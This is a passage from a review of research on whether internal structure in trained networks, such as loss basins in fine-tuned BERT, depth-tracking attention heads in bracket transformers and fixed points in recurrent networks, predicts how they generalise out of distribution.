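The basins might simply separate better models from worse ones. The larger group averaged 84.4% on the ID test and the smaller one 83.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points within each group. Relative to the spread within groups, the two differed more on the ID test than on the word-overlap cases. Position was also more strongly correlated with ID accuracy (0.74) than with accuracy on those cases (0.67). For the paraphrase models, the correlations were 0.86 with the ID score and 0.64 with the OOD score.

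Juneja and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that the groups differ mainly in their use of syntax. They point out that models that avoid the clause shortcut tend to have lower ID accuracy, which would be unexpected if the groups differed only in general quality. They note that they measured ID accuracy and the convexity gap on the same validation set, which may inflate the correlation between them.

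Their published correlations allow a further check. With $S$ for position, $B$ for accuracy on the word-overlap cases and $A$ for ID accuracy, the correlation between $S$ and $B$ with $A$ held constant is

$$r_{SB \cdot A} = \frac{r_{SB} - r_{SA}\, r_{BA}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{SA}^2)(1 - r_{BA}^2)}}$$

ID accuracy had no correlation above 0.49 with any of the HANS scores. With $r_{BA} = 0.49$, the formula gives 0.53, and a lower $r_{BA}$ would give a higher result. Position therefore seems to carry information about OOD behaviour that ID accuracy does not. The check is imperfect because ID accuracy on a finite test is a noisy measure of a model's general quality, so holding it constant removes only part of the influence of general quality.

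Plain distance is a harder rival to dismiss. The Euclidean distance between two models is the length of the straight line between their weights, and calculating it requires no data and no loss. Juneja and colleagues repeated the clustering with this and other measures:

| Measure used to cluster the models | Correlation with HANS word-overlap accuracy | Correlation with PAWS-QQP score |
|---|---|---|
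| Convexity gap | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Area under the loss curve along the line | 0.67 | – |
| Euclidean distance | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Barrier height | 0.50 | – |

Distance did almost as well as the convexity gap on HANS and better on the paraphrase test. The ridges may keep the groups apart during training, in which case distance merely reflects the basins. Juneja and colleagues also consider the reverse, that distance is what matters for the generalisation rule. The convexity gap and distance are related differently within groups than between them, which suggests that the ridges are more than a by-product of distance. This doesn't show which of the two matters for behaviour. Juneja and colleagues also preferred the convexity gap partly because it produced clearer groups than barrier height, which makes the results somewhat optimistic.

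### One pretrained starting point

All 100 models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, so the basins could be peculiar to that one pretrained BERT. Juneja and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was pretrained for longer. The fine-tuned RoBERTa models had barriers of similar size but formed no clear groups, and they did much better on the word-overlap cases, scoring roughly 70% to 80%.

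The barriers also varied with model size. In the smallest BERT they tested, barriers separated all kinds of pairs, while there were none between copies of BERT-large. Yet D'Amour and colleagues found that HANS accuracy varied with the fine-tuning seed in BERT-large. D'Amour and colleagues used different pretrained copies, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that models can differ in OOD behaviour without a barrier between them.

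When Juneja and colleagues trained the classifier on its own before fine-tuning the rest of BERT, most of the barriers disappeared, but the distribution of scores on the word-overlap cases shifted only slightly. This is another hint that the basins were not responsible for most of the variation in behaviour, since removing them should otherwise have had a larger effect.

More recent work also shows that basin comparisons depend on how the models started. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), barrier-free lines typically require either a shared early part of training or a rearrangement of one model's weights to match the other's. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) retrained transformers from new initial weights, matched up their attention heads, and found barrier-free lines on small datasets but not on large ones such as ImageNet, despite an extensive search.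 Basin membership cannot sort runs into groups if every run appears to be in its own basin, or if all runs appear to share one. The second problem arises in *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026), where image models fine-tuned on a handful of pictures had no barriers between any of three seeds on any of three datasets.

The ridges between the BERT models may also depend on how one aligns the weights. Juneja and colleagues searched for a reordering of neurons that would align the models and found that none was needed, so they think the basins are probably separate. But networks can have other symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the outputs the same. *BUMP* (2026), a paper on interpolation between networks, credits a 2025 study with finding the first barrier-free lines between transformers by using a broader class of symmetries than reordering. Nobody appears to have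 applied that method to these 100 models.

### Stitching the models together

A basin describes all the weights at once, so it doesn't show where in the network the two groups differ. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* by stitching models together. They ran a sentence through the early layers of one model, passed the result directly to the remaining layers of another, and measured the combined network's accuracy on ID examples. If accuracy stays high, the second model can use what the first computed.

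The researchers took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 models on the word-overlap cases and stitched pairs of them together, using the early layers of one model and the remaining layers of the other. Stitching at early layers barely reduced accuracy, whichever models they combined. When the first model supplied more than three quarters of the layers, combining a good model with a bad one reduced accuracy considerably, while combining two models from the same group still barely reduced it. Since BERT has twelve layers, the groups seem to diverge in about the last three. A statistical comparison of the models' internal activity on the same inputs also found the difference in the late layers.

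The classifiers' different starting weights are unlikely to explain the result, because those weights also differed within each group. But the 190 pairs come from only 20 models, so the confidence intervals, which Brown and colleagues computed over pairs, are probably too narrow. They also selected the models by their OOD scores, leaving out the 80 with scores in between, and did not test whether stitching could find the groups without those scores. They propose that all the models build similar features early on and come to rely on a shortcut or a syntactic rule only in the final layers. The stitching results support the claim that the models differ in the final layers, but do not show what those layers compute.

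### Barriers and mechanisms

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, went further and conjectured that a loss barrier between two networks implies that they use different mechanisms. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 pictures, whose location indicated the class. Networks trained on these pictures relied on the box, while networks trained on the originals ignored it. Every straight line between the two kinds of network crossed a barrier, even after their neurons were reordered, but simple curved paths avoided it.

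Lubana and colleagues use "mechanism" in an unusual sense, in which two models share a mechanism if the same changes to the input, such as moving the box, leave their performance intact. This is close to the idea of a generalisation rule, and two models with quite different circuits could share a mechanism in this sense. The networks also learned from different data, so the experiment did not test whether seeds alone produce such a difference. The conjecture is also one-way, since Lubana and colleagues allow that models with different mechanisms can be connected without a barrier.

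They also tried to create barriers deliberately. They took networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them on 2,500 pictures without it, adding a term to the loss that rewarded a barrier between the old weights and the new. Another term rewarded similar internal responses to pictures with and without the box. When they replaced the picture but kept the box, networks that had been fine-tuned in the ordinary way still named the box's class 83% to 90% of the time. With both extra terms, this fell to 9%, about the level of guessing. Both terms were important, because the barrier term helped move the network to a different mechanism and the other helped select the one they wanted.

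Knowing that a ridge separates two models is not enough to know which rule either has learned, which is a reason not to treat a basin as a mechanism. The results of interpolating between the BERT models support this. Interpolating between two bag-of-words models produced models with a lower loss on the word-overlap cases than the original two, so their basin also contains models that generalise better. Juneja and colleagues found curved paths from one group to the other along which in-distribution loss stayed nearly constant while out-of-distribution loss rose and fell.

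Researchers also cannot ablate a basin, because basin membership describes how a model's weights relate to those of the other 99 models. The model's answer to a sentence depends on its own weights and would be the same without the others. Basin membership is therefore best understood as a marker of some other difference between the models. It may reflect an event early in fine-tuning that steered a run into one region, or a component in the last few layers that detects clauses in one group of models and is weak or missing in the other. To find out which, researchers would have to identify a structure within individual models, such as an attention head, and test whether it differs between models that apply different rules.

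## Attention patterns and generalisation rules in populations of small transformers

Unlike a basin, an attention head is part of a single network, so a researcher can look for the same kind of head in many runs and then disable it. Li and colleagues did both in their bracket study and found that certain attention patterns on ordinary strings predicted which rule a network would apply to unfamiliar ones. But when they made the attention uniform, some networks followed the predicted rule more closely than before.

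### The bracket population

Both rules are easiest to state in terms of nesting depth, the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets so far:

$$d(j) = o(j) - c(j)$$

In this notation, the counting rule requires $d(n) = 0$ and the nesting rule also requires $d(j) \ge 0$ at every position. Take the string `())(()`:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
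| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Nesting depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The depth ends at zero, so the counting rule accepts the sequence. The nesting rule rejects it because the second closing bracket has nothing to close, which makes the depth −1 at position 3. A position with negative depth is a violation.

The OOD test consists of 1,000 strings like this one, and OOD accuracy is the share of them that a network rejects. This accuracy is 0% for a network that only counts and 100% for one that applies the nesting rule perfectly.

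The 18 configurations combine one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and a weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. Li and colleagues trained each configuration with five initialisations and three data orders, for 270 runs. The networks have only 53,000 to 153,000 weights, so training took only about 25 GPU-hours.

The population first appeared in a workshop paper, *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), which released the weights of all 270 networks. The title refers to genetic studies that compare identical and fraternal twins to estimate how much of a trait's variation is inherited. The paper also covered LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time. These consistently learned the hierarchical rule, so a population of them would have had far less variation to explain.

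### Which rules the networks learned

Among the transformers, 66 had an OOD accuracy of exactly 0%, and 61 of those had one layer. Another 28 scored at least 90%. These all had two or three layers, but only three of them rejected every OOD string. Networks that converged on the nesting rule often did so long after they had mastered the training task.

The number of layers and the weight decay had the largest effects. No one-layer network learned to nest, two-layer networks strongly favoured nesting, and three-layer networks varied the most. Weight decay made counting more common in networks with one or three layers and nesting more common in those with two. The number of heads per layer made no significant difference. Chance also mattered, since changing only the initialisation or only the data order often moved OOD accuracy by ten points or more, and by over 90 points in the most extreme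 case.

Unexpectedly, eighteen networks accepted an OOD string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise, which gave them an OOD accuracy of about 55%. They cannot have used this first-symbol heuristic on ID strings, because it gets half of the negative examples wrong and their ID accuracy was at least 99%.

Li and colleagues attribute the heuristic to a vestigial circuit that forms early in training and that the network later learns to suppress, but only on inputs like its training data. All 18 networks had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Weight decay would probably have removed such a remnant. One-layer networks that ended up counting often seemed to pass through a phase with the same 55% accuracy. This evidence comes from behaviour and timing rather than from locating the circuit. If the explanation is right, Saphra's comparison with the whale's hip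 bones needs qualifying, because a remnant with no detectable effect on ordinary inputs can still determine the answer on unfamiliar ones.

### Heads that track nesting depth

Li and colleagues examined how each head divides its attention at the final marker, where the network gives its answer. Let $a(j)$ be the share that goes to position $j$. A head favours violations on a string if some threshold $t > 0$ separates the two kinds of position:

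$$a(j) \ge t \iff d(j) < 0$$

It favours non-violations if the same holds with $d(j) \ge 0$. Two invented heads applied to `())(()` show the difference. The rest of their attention goes to the start and end markers.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Head favouring violations | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Head favouring non-violations | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

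A hierarchical head does one or the other on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. Nearly all such heads are either violation-detecting heads, which consistently favour violations, or sign-matching heads, which favour violations if the string ends at a negative depth and non-violations otherwise.

The two types behave alike on training strings with too many closing brackets, because those strings end below depth zero. They differ on strings that contain a violation but end with too many opening brackets. They also differ on every OOD string, because all of those end at depth zero, and on such strings a sign-matching head attends most to the positions with no violation.

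Among networks with a hierarchical head on ID data, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% only the violation-detecting type, and 8% both. But a quarter of the heads that matched signs on ID strings became violation detectors on OOD strings.

Hierarchical heads never appeared in a first layer, plausibly because an earlier layer has to compute the depth before a head can attend according to it. One-layer networks therefore have no hierarchical heads, and they also never follow the nesting rule.

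### How well the heads predict the rule

Li and colleagues predicted that a network would nest on OOD strings if it had at least one hierarchical head on ID strings. They tested this on the 180 networks with two or three layers, counting a network as nesting if its OOD accuracy exceeded 50%. Of the networks with such a head, 96% nested (precision), and 68% of the nesting networks had such a head (recall). The other 32% may compute the rule without any visible pattern, which Wen and colleagues had proved possible in a related bracket task.

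A high precision is less impressive when most networks nest anyway. In this population only 2% of the two-layer networks scored below 20% on the OOD test. A better summary is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Suppose a predictor gives every network a score. If $s_N$ is the score of a randomly chosen nesting network and $s_C$ that of a randomly chosen network that does not nest, then

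$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_N > s_C) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_N = s_C)$$

The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, however common nesting is. It can also be calculated for a yes-or-no predictor, such as whether a network has the head. If 70% of nesting networks have the head and 10% of the others do, then among pairs of one nesting network and one other, only the nesting network has the head in 63% of pairs, and the two are tied in 34%. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.63 + 0.17 = 0.80.

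Li and colleagues compared three predictors on held-out networks. In one test, they fitted the predictors to 150 randomly chosen networks and scored them on the other 120. In the other, they held out all 30 networks with a given number of layers and weight decay.

| Predictor | 120 random networks | An unseen setting |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hierarchical head on ID strings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention on ID strings | 0.88 | 0.75 |
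| Layers, width and weight decay alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the random splits, a network's configuration alone predicted its rule better than its internal structure did. Those splits include the one-layer networks, which have no hierarchical heads and never nest, making prediction easier for every method. The heads' score of 0.85 therefore partly reflects the pooling of different configurations.

The configuration-based predictor falls to 0.54 because all 30 held-out networks have the same number of layers and the same weight decay, so it can rank them only by width, which hardly matters. The heads' 0.73 is more informative. It measures how well the heads separate networks that differ only in seed and width, and it is well above chance but far from reliable. Even this figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers defined hierarchical heads while studying these same 270 networks.

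Comparisons within settings point the same way. In every setting whose networks ranged from below to above 50% OOD accuracy, the median accuracy of networks without a hierarchical head was no higher than the lower quartile of those with one. Li and colleagues name only one setting, three layers with a weight decay of 0.001, in which the difference was statistically significant. This is not surprising with 30 networks per setting, because even if half of them have the head, the separation must be equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.71 to reach the 5% level in their test.

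The general statistics in the table, such as the largest attention share and the share that falls on the last tenth of the string, do not measure nesting depth. Yet they predicted the rule at least as well as the hierarchical heads did, so the success of the forecast is weak evidence that depth-tracking in particular matters. Nesting networks seem to differ from counting networks in many aspects of their attention, and depth-tracking is the easiest of these to interpret.

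### English questions

The current version of the study adds a population of models that come much closer to differing only in their seed. These 79 language models turn English statements into questions and share one configuration, with six layers and about 19 million weights each. Li and colleagues followed a training procedure from Qin and colleagues. As in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the training questions fit both a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary and one that moves the first auxiliary.

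The counterpart of a hierarchical head is one in the first three layers that gives more than 20% of its attention to the main auxiliary, on at least 80% of ID sentences, at the moment the model begins the question. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. As a forecast that the model would apply the main-auxiliary rule, the head had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. These figures imply the following counts:

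| | Mostly moves the main auxiliary | Mostly does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the head | 45 | 14 | 59 |
| Lacks the head | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 53 | 26 | 79 |

Of the models with the head, 76% learned the main-auxiliary rule, against 40% of those without it. The correlation is about 0.34, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.52. Using the head to predict the rule therefore has a precision of 76%, only modestly better than the 67% from predicting the rule for every model. Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.76 for a different target, whether a model belongs to the cluster that applies the main-auxiliary rule. With the 50% cut-off, the counts above give an AUROC of about 0.66.

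The definition of the head may explain part of this. In every ID sentence the main auxiliary is also the first one, so a head that finds the first auxiliary also passes the test. Some of the 14 models with the head and the wrong rule may have heads of that kind. Checking the heads on OOD sentences would distinguish the two kinds, but the forecast would then need OOD data as well as ID data. The result does not depend on the exact cut-offs, since models with the head scored higher on average across a wide range of them.

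The association thus survives when nearly all the variation comes from the seed, but it is weaker than the bracket study's headline figures suggest.

### Flattening the attention

Li and colleagues tested whether the bracket networks depend on these patterns by flattening the attention of all the heads at once and measuring accuracy again. They flattened all the heads so that every network received the same treatment.

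The effect depended on the type of head a network had on OOD strings. Networks with violation-detecting heads became less accurate, as expected if those heads help to apply the nesting rule, while networks with sign-matching heads became more accurate, so attention had been interfering with the rule. Yet the two types predict nesting about equally well. Flattening one head at a time, or replacing each head's attention with its average over the test strings, gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

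A general bias towards answering no cannot explain much of the improvement in OOD accuracy. Such a bias would raise OOD accuracy even if the network were no better at recognising correct nesting, because the right answer to every OOD string is no. But it would also lower ID accuracy, because half the ID strings require a yes, and flattening reduced ID accuracy by only 0.5 points on average.

Sign-matching heads are associated with nesting but work against it. They are more common in networks trained with weight decay, which is evidence that they are not vestigial. Li and colleagues suggest that they are either spandrels or heads that malfunction on OOD strings. A malfunction is plausible because no training string that ends at depth zero contains a violation. On an OOD string, a sign-matching head may respond to the final depth as it would in a properly nested string, directing attention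 away from the violation.

This contrast between the types appeared only when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on OOD strings. When they classified heads on ID strings, as a forecast requires, flattening tended to lower OOD accuracy for both types, presumably in part because many heads that match signs on ID strings detect violations on OOD strings. The pattern used for the forecast is therefore not quite the same as the pattern that suppresses the rule.

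Li and colleagues disabled the relevant heads in all 59 question models that had them, with almost no effect. Replacing the heads' attention with its average changed OOD accuracy by +0.2 points (95% interval −0.4 to +0.9), and flattening it changed OOD accuracy by −0.7 points (−2.0 to +0.4). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out large effects that cancel out. ID accuracy remained perfect. Li and colleagues therefore present the suppression they found in the bracket networks as proof that suppression can happen rather than as a general result.

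These results weaken the claim that a correlation across seeds reveals a cause. Two types of head had similar correlations with nesting, but ablation suggested that they played opposite roles. In the population where little but the seed varied, the predictive head had no measurable effect. The correlations alone could not have shown either result. Saphra's wording, that the structure and the behaviour are probably "actually linked", fits these results if a link includes being a marker, but not if it means that the structure produces the behaviour. The bracket networks are also a limited test of what seeds can show, because they differ in configuration as well as seed.

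### Prediction as the goal

Li and colleagues take an instrumentalist position, so they do not regard the missing causal role as a failure. Instrumentalism is the view in the philosophy of science that theories are tools for predicting observations. An instrumentalist may treat a quark as a convenient variable in a theory that works, without holding, as a realist does, that quarks exist. Li and colleagues treat hierarchical attention as part of a scientific model of the network, without insisting that they have found the mechanism of nesting. They consider the model good if it predicts how the network will treat new inputs. They want to simulate the network, whereas much interpretability research aims to find features that let people control one.

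*Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop paper from the project, made the point more combatively, challenging the common belief that causal intervention is the only basis for explaining how a model behaves.

Ablating the bracket networks' attention by flattening it lowered accuracy on ID strings by only half a point but had large effects on OOD strings. Someone who tested only on ID strings might have concluded that the attention patterns were unimportant. Across networks, the effects on ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of only 0.24. This correlation may be low partly because the ID effects are so small that they are mostly measurement noise, but the ID test would still be a poor guide to whether the attention patterns matter.

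Li and colleagues suspect that networks contain backup circuits, which take over when an ablation removes the main circuit but work well only on familiar inputs. Backups are an old problem for ablation tests. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) traces the reasoning behind such tests to David Hume's definition of a cause: "if the first object had not been, the second had never existed". If two circuits can each do a job alone, removing either one changes nothing, so neither counts as a cause under Hume's definition.

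Ablation can also make an attention pattern seem more useful than it is. A network that never had perfectly even attention during training may fail when its attention is flattened because its later layers receive unfamiliar input, even if the ablated pattern carried no useful information. The average-attention version is less extreme, and it agrees with the flattening result, which makes this explanation less likely for the bracket networks. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes head ablation as the strongest available method for establishing causation in networks, but also lists such shifts in input as a complication.

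Li and colleagues cite twin studies as a respected correlational method, but these studies support a narrower conclusion than the analogy might suggest. They estimate how much of the variation in a trait is genetic, and researchers need other methods to identify the gene responsible.

### The case for finding the mechanism

Joshi and colleagues, replying to researchers who judge interpretability by practical success alone, argue that success on a test supports wider conclusions only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the same test and fail elsewhere. Finding hierarchical heads does not rule out such explanations. If these heads accompany nesting because both tend to arise at a certain depth and weight decay, a change to the training recipe could produce one without the other. Joshi and colleagues also worry about how researchers word their claims. In their pilot study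 of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, about half could be read as stronger than the method behind them justified.

The best evidence that mechanisms matter for prediction comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They worked mainly with one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to predict which of its answers would be correct after the prompts changed. One task is to decide whether an item's cost lies between two prices, and the out-of-distribution prompts give those prices in a different currency.

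One study first used interchange interventions to locate activity that carries a variable the model needs for the task. It then trained one probe on that activity and another of the same kind on activity that does not carry the variable. Both probes learned from in-distribution prompts to tell correct answers from wrong ones. On out-of-distribution prompts, the probe on the activity that carries the variable had the higher AUROC in seven of ten tests. When the task was to identify the unrepeated name in a sentence and the names came from another language, it scored 0.81, against 0.54 for the other probe. When the sentences followed a rephrased template, it scored 0.67, against 0.75 for the other probe.

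In another method, Huang and colleagues copied the variable's value from the test prompt into the model's runs on other prompts and checked whether the answers changed to match. If they did, the original answer was probably correct. This method was the best predictor of correctness in eight of the ten tests.

These results do not contradict the bracket study, because Huang and colleagues predicted which inputs one model would get right, while Li and colleagues predicted which of many models would follow a rule. A head that plays no part in any individual answer can still help predict which models follow the nesting rule if it tends to form in the same training runs as that rule. Huang and colleagues also found the converse, even within a single model. Activity in early layers had strong causal effects on the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes that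 information whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

Finding the mechanism depends on intervening in the right place. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studied two-layer transformers that predict the next bracket in strings with 20 to 40 kinds of bracket. A probe could recover the nesting depth from the residual stream, but deleting the directions the probe used made almost no difference to accuracy. In the harder versions of the task, blocking attention from a closing bracket's position to the opening bracket it must match reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 points, while blocking a random connection reduced accuracy by 1.4 points.

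The networks do use the depth information they store. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the signals from which the second layer computes its attention, they found that this information helped to determine where that attention went. The question models may likewise use information about the main auxiliary, since the null result shows only that flattening or averaging certain heads' attention makes no difference.

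Current tools for large language models do not do well by the instrumentalists' own standard either. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* reports a related problem with the simplified versions of a network that researchers build to make its workings easier to understand. These versions usually matched the original network less well on out-of-distribution inputs, sometimes failing to generalise where the original succeeded, or the reverse.

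For networks trained on brackets, Wen and colleagues reasoned that a matched pair should not influence what comes next, so its contributions to the attention output should cancel out. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a two-layer transformer needs this balance to predict perfectly on strings of every length. Among the networks they trained, those with more balanced attention generalised better. When they added a loss term that rewarded balance, the resulting networks handled longer strings better. Nobody appears to have tried similarly encouraging or suppressing hierarchical heads during training, before the network has settled on counting or nesting.

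## Populations of recurrent networks in computational neuroscience

Neuroscientists train networks on tasks that they also give to animals, such as comparing two signals a few seconds apart, and look for similarities between the networks' activity and brain recordings. A similarity may arise because the task requires it or because of an accident of one training run, and researchers need many networks to tell which. They usually use small recurrent networks, like the 30 that He and colleagues trained to track parity, which take little enough compute to train by the thousand. Researchers can also use these populations to test the link between internal structure and generalisation in an architecture other than the transformer.

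### Recurrent networks and fixed points

A recurrent network reads its input one time step at a time and keeps a state, a list of numbers that it updates at each step. In the simplest kind, called a vanilla network, the state $h_t$ depends on the previous state and the current input $x_t$:

$$h_t = \tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)$$

The tanh function squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state.

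A fixed point is a state $h^*$ that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. Near a fixed point, the network behaves almost linearly:

$$h_t - h^* \approx J\,(h_{t-1} - h^*)$$

Here $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the update. A small deviation from the fixed point along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is multiplied by $\lambda^k$ after $k$ steps. It decays if $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, grows if $\lambda$ is above 1, and stays the same size if $\lambda = 1$. A fixed point is stable if every small deviation decays. A continuous line of fixed points, called a line attractor, can store a quantity because the state stays wherever on the line an input puts it. A network can also settle into a limit cycle, a loop of states that it repeats indefinitely.

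The delayed discrimination task shows why these properties matter for generalisation. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which the network receives two pulses with strengths between 2 and 10, separated by 5 to 20 steps. The network must report which pulse was stronger, so it has to store the first strength during the delay. Suppose one hypothetical network has a perfect line attractor ($\lambda = 1$), while another's stored value shrinks by half a percent per step ($\lambda = 0.995$). If the strengths are whole numbers, both networks get every training comparison right. The hardest case for the second network is a 10 followed by a 9 after 20 steps, when its stored value is $10 \times 0.995^{20} \approx 9.05$. After 40 steps the stored value is 8.18, so the second network gives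 the wrong answer while the first is still right.

### What thousands of networks share

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. They used 30 seeds for each of 96 configurations, which combined four recurrent architectures, two activation functions (nonlinearities such as tanh), three network sizes and four weight-penalty strengths.

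In one task, three inputs are usually zero but occasionally +1 or −1, and the network must keep outputting the last nonzero value of each. A typical trained network had eight stable fixed points, one for each possible combination of outputs, arranged roughly like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points lay between them, and the network's state passed near these as it moved from one corner to another.

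Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the geometry of the networks' activity by measuring how well a linear transformation of one network's activity matched another's. By this measure, the networks clustered by architecture and activation function. The researchers also reduced each network to a graph of its fixed points and the probabilities of moving between them, and these graphs were much more alike across networks than the geometry was. Geometry could also be misleading, because in a task that requires adding up one noisy signal and ignoring another, a trained network could match an untrained one better than it matched a trained network with a different activation function.

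The comparison of graphs probably overstates the agreement slightly. It works only for networks with the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded those with an unusual number, less than 10% of the population. These were the networks most likely to have worked differently. The shared graphs are also evidence that the same structure recurs across networks, rather than that structure varies with generalisation, so they can't show whether a difference in fixed points would change how a network generalises.

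### Dynamics and extrapolation

In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 10,000 two-neuron networks to move from the state (1, 0) to the state (0, 1) at time 10. The loss depended only on the state at that moment, so networks that did equally well on the task could behave very differently afterwards. Some came to rest at a stable fixed point near the target, others circled on a limit cycle near it, and others passed through the target and decayed towards zero.

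They then trained 400 vanilla networks, with 20 to 50 neurons each, on each of three laboratory tasks. In interval reproduction, the network receives a Ready pulse and, 20 to 50 steps later, a Set pulse. It must then produce a Go pulse after the same interval. One network used a single path through its states for both intervals. The Ready pulse started it along a path that ended in a Go pulse, and the Set pulse shifted it to another point on that path. This works within the training range, but if the Set pulse comes too late, the network reaches the end of the path and produces its Go pulse before the Set pulse arrives. Another network used separate paths for the two intervals and went into a limit cycle if the Set pulse did not arrive.

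To sort the networks into types, Turner and colleagues simulated each one for much longer than a training trial. They merged paths that converged and compressed the result into a small graph of its loops, outputs and responses to pulses. A few graphs described most of the networks:

| Task | Number of common types | Share of the 400 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Interval reproduction | 4 | 93% |
| Interval discrimination (which of two intervals is longer) | 4 | 88% |
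| Delayed discrimination | 8 | 69% |

The graphs match the networks' behaviour outside the training range partly by construction, because both come from running the same network for longer than in training. A stricter test is to predict a network's type from its activity on training trials alone. The researchers measured features such as how sharply the path curved after the Ready pulse, fitted a classifier to 90% of the networks and tested it on the rest, repeating this 50 times. The classifier did better than chance, but in interval reproduction it confused the two most common types, which differ only in what happens after the Go pulse.

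This is the same kind of forecast as predicting the nesting rule from attention on ordinary bracket strings. Pooling is a concern here too, because the 400 networks come in four sizes and the classifier may be relying partly on size.

Architecture also affected which types appeared. The most common type among gated recurrent units, a more elaborate kind of recurrent network, did not appear in any of the 400 vanilla networks.

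Turner and colleagues also trained networks on the signal-adding task from the 2019 study. Consistent with the earlier result, these networks differed in degree but did not fall into distinct types. Their errors on unfamiliar inputs still varied considerably, but Turner and colleagues found no significant correlation between these errors and several measures of the dynamics. The evidence for a link between dynamics and extrapolation therefore comes from tasks on which networks do fall into distinct types. Turner and colleagues conjecture that a task allows more varied solutions if it requires an informative output only at the end of a trial rather than at every step. The two-neuron task fits this idea, but they did not test it by changing when a task requires its output.

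### What controls the spread

Huang, Singh and colleagues measured how much solutions vary and what makes them vary more or less. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, with 50 seeds per condition, and stopped each run soon after its training loss fell below a set threshold. For each network, they fitted a matrix $A$ that predicts its next state from its recent ones. The distance between the dynamics of two networks is the difference that remains after the best rotation or reflection $C$:

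$$d(A_1, A_2) = \min_{C} \; \lVert A_1 - C A_2 C^{-1} \rVert$$

To check that the distances were not just noise, they split the activity of single networks in two and compared the halves. The distances between halves averaged about a tenth of those between networks. They also measured the distance between the networks' weights, after reordering neurons to find the best match. They measured OOD variation as the standard deviation of the loss across networks when they doubled the delay in delayed discrimination, or the whole trial in the other tasks.

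| Change in the configuration | Spread in dynamics | Spread in weights | Spread in OOD loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| More demanding task | lower | higher | lower |
| Stronger feature learning | lower | higher | higher |
| Larger networks | lower | lower | lower |
| Penalty favouring simpler weights | lower | lower | lower |

In delayed discrimination, lengthening the training delay made the task more demanding, as did requiring the networks to report the size of the difference between the pulses as well as its sign. The second change also produced additional line attractors. Both changes made the networks' dynamics and OOD losses more alike, even though their weights ended up further apart.

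Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal features instead of using the random ones it started with. Strengthening it made the networks' dynamics more alike but their OOD losses more varied. Huang, Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the average OOD loss also rose in three of the four tasks. Some of the extra variation may be due to scale, because the standard deviation of a loss often grows with its mean. But the result is still a reason not to infer similar generalisation from similar activity on training trials. In the invented example, the two networks' stored values differ by less than 10% after 20 steps, but a small difference in $\lambda$ still changes the answer after 40.

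The table describes whole populations, so it doesn't show whether the networks with unusual dynamics also have unusual OOD losses. Finding out would require comparing the two measurements network by network. The table is still useful for designing that comparison, because small networks and easy tasks should give more variation.

Varying the seed may also miss solutions that ordinary training rarely finds. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that trains networks one after another and penalises each for activity that is linearly predictable from the earlier networks' activity. The resulting networks stored information in constantly changing activity rather than in fixed points, and sometimes did better on difficult OOD tests. A structure may therefore appear with every seed because training favours it rather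 than because the task requires it.

Ordinary training can produce varied solutions. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) trained networks to switch between rhythms like those in brain recordings. In most runs, the neurons that produced the slow theta rhythm were relatively independent of the others, but other aspects of the networks' organisation varied between runs.

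### Individual differences between image networks

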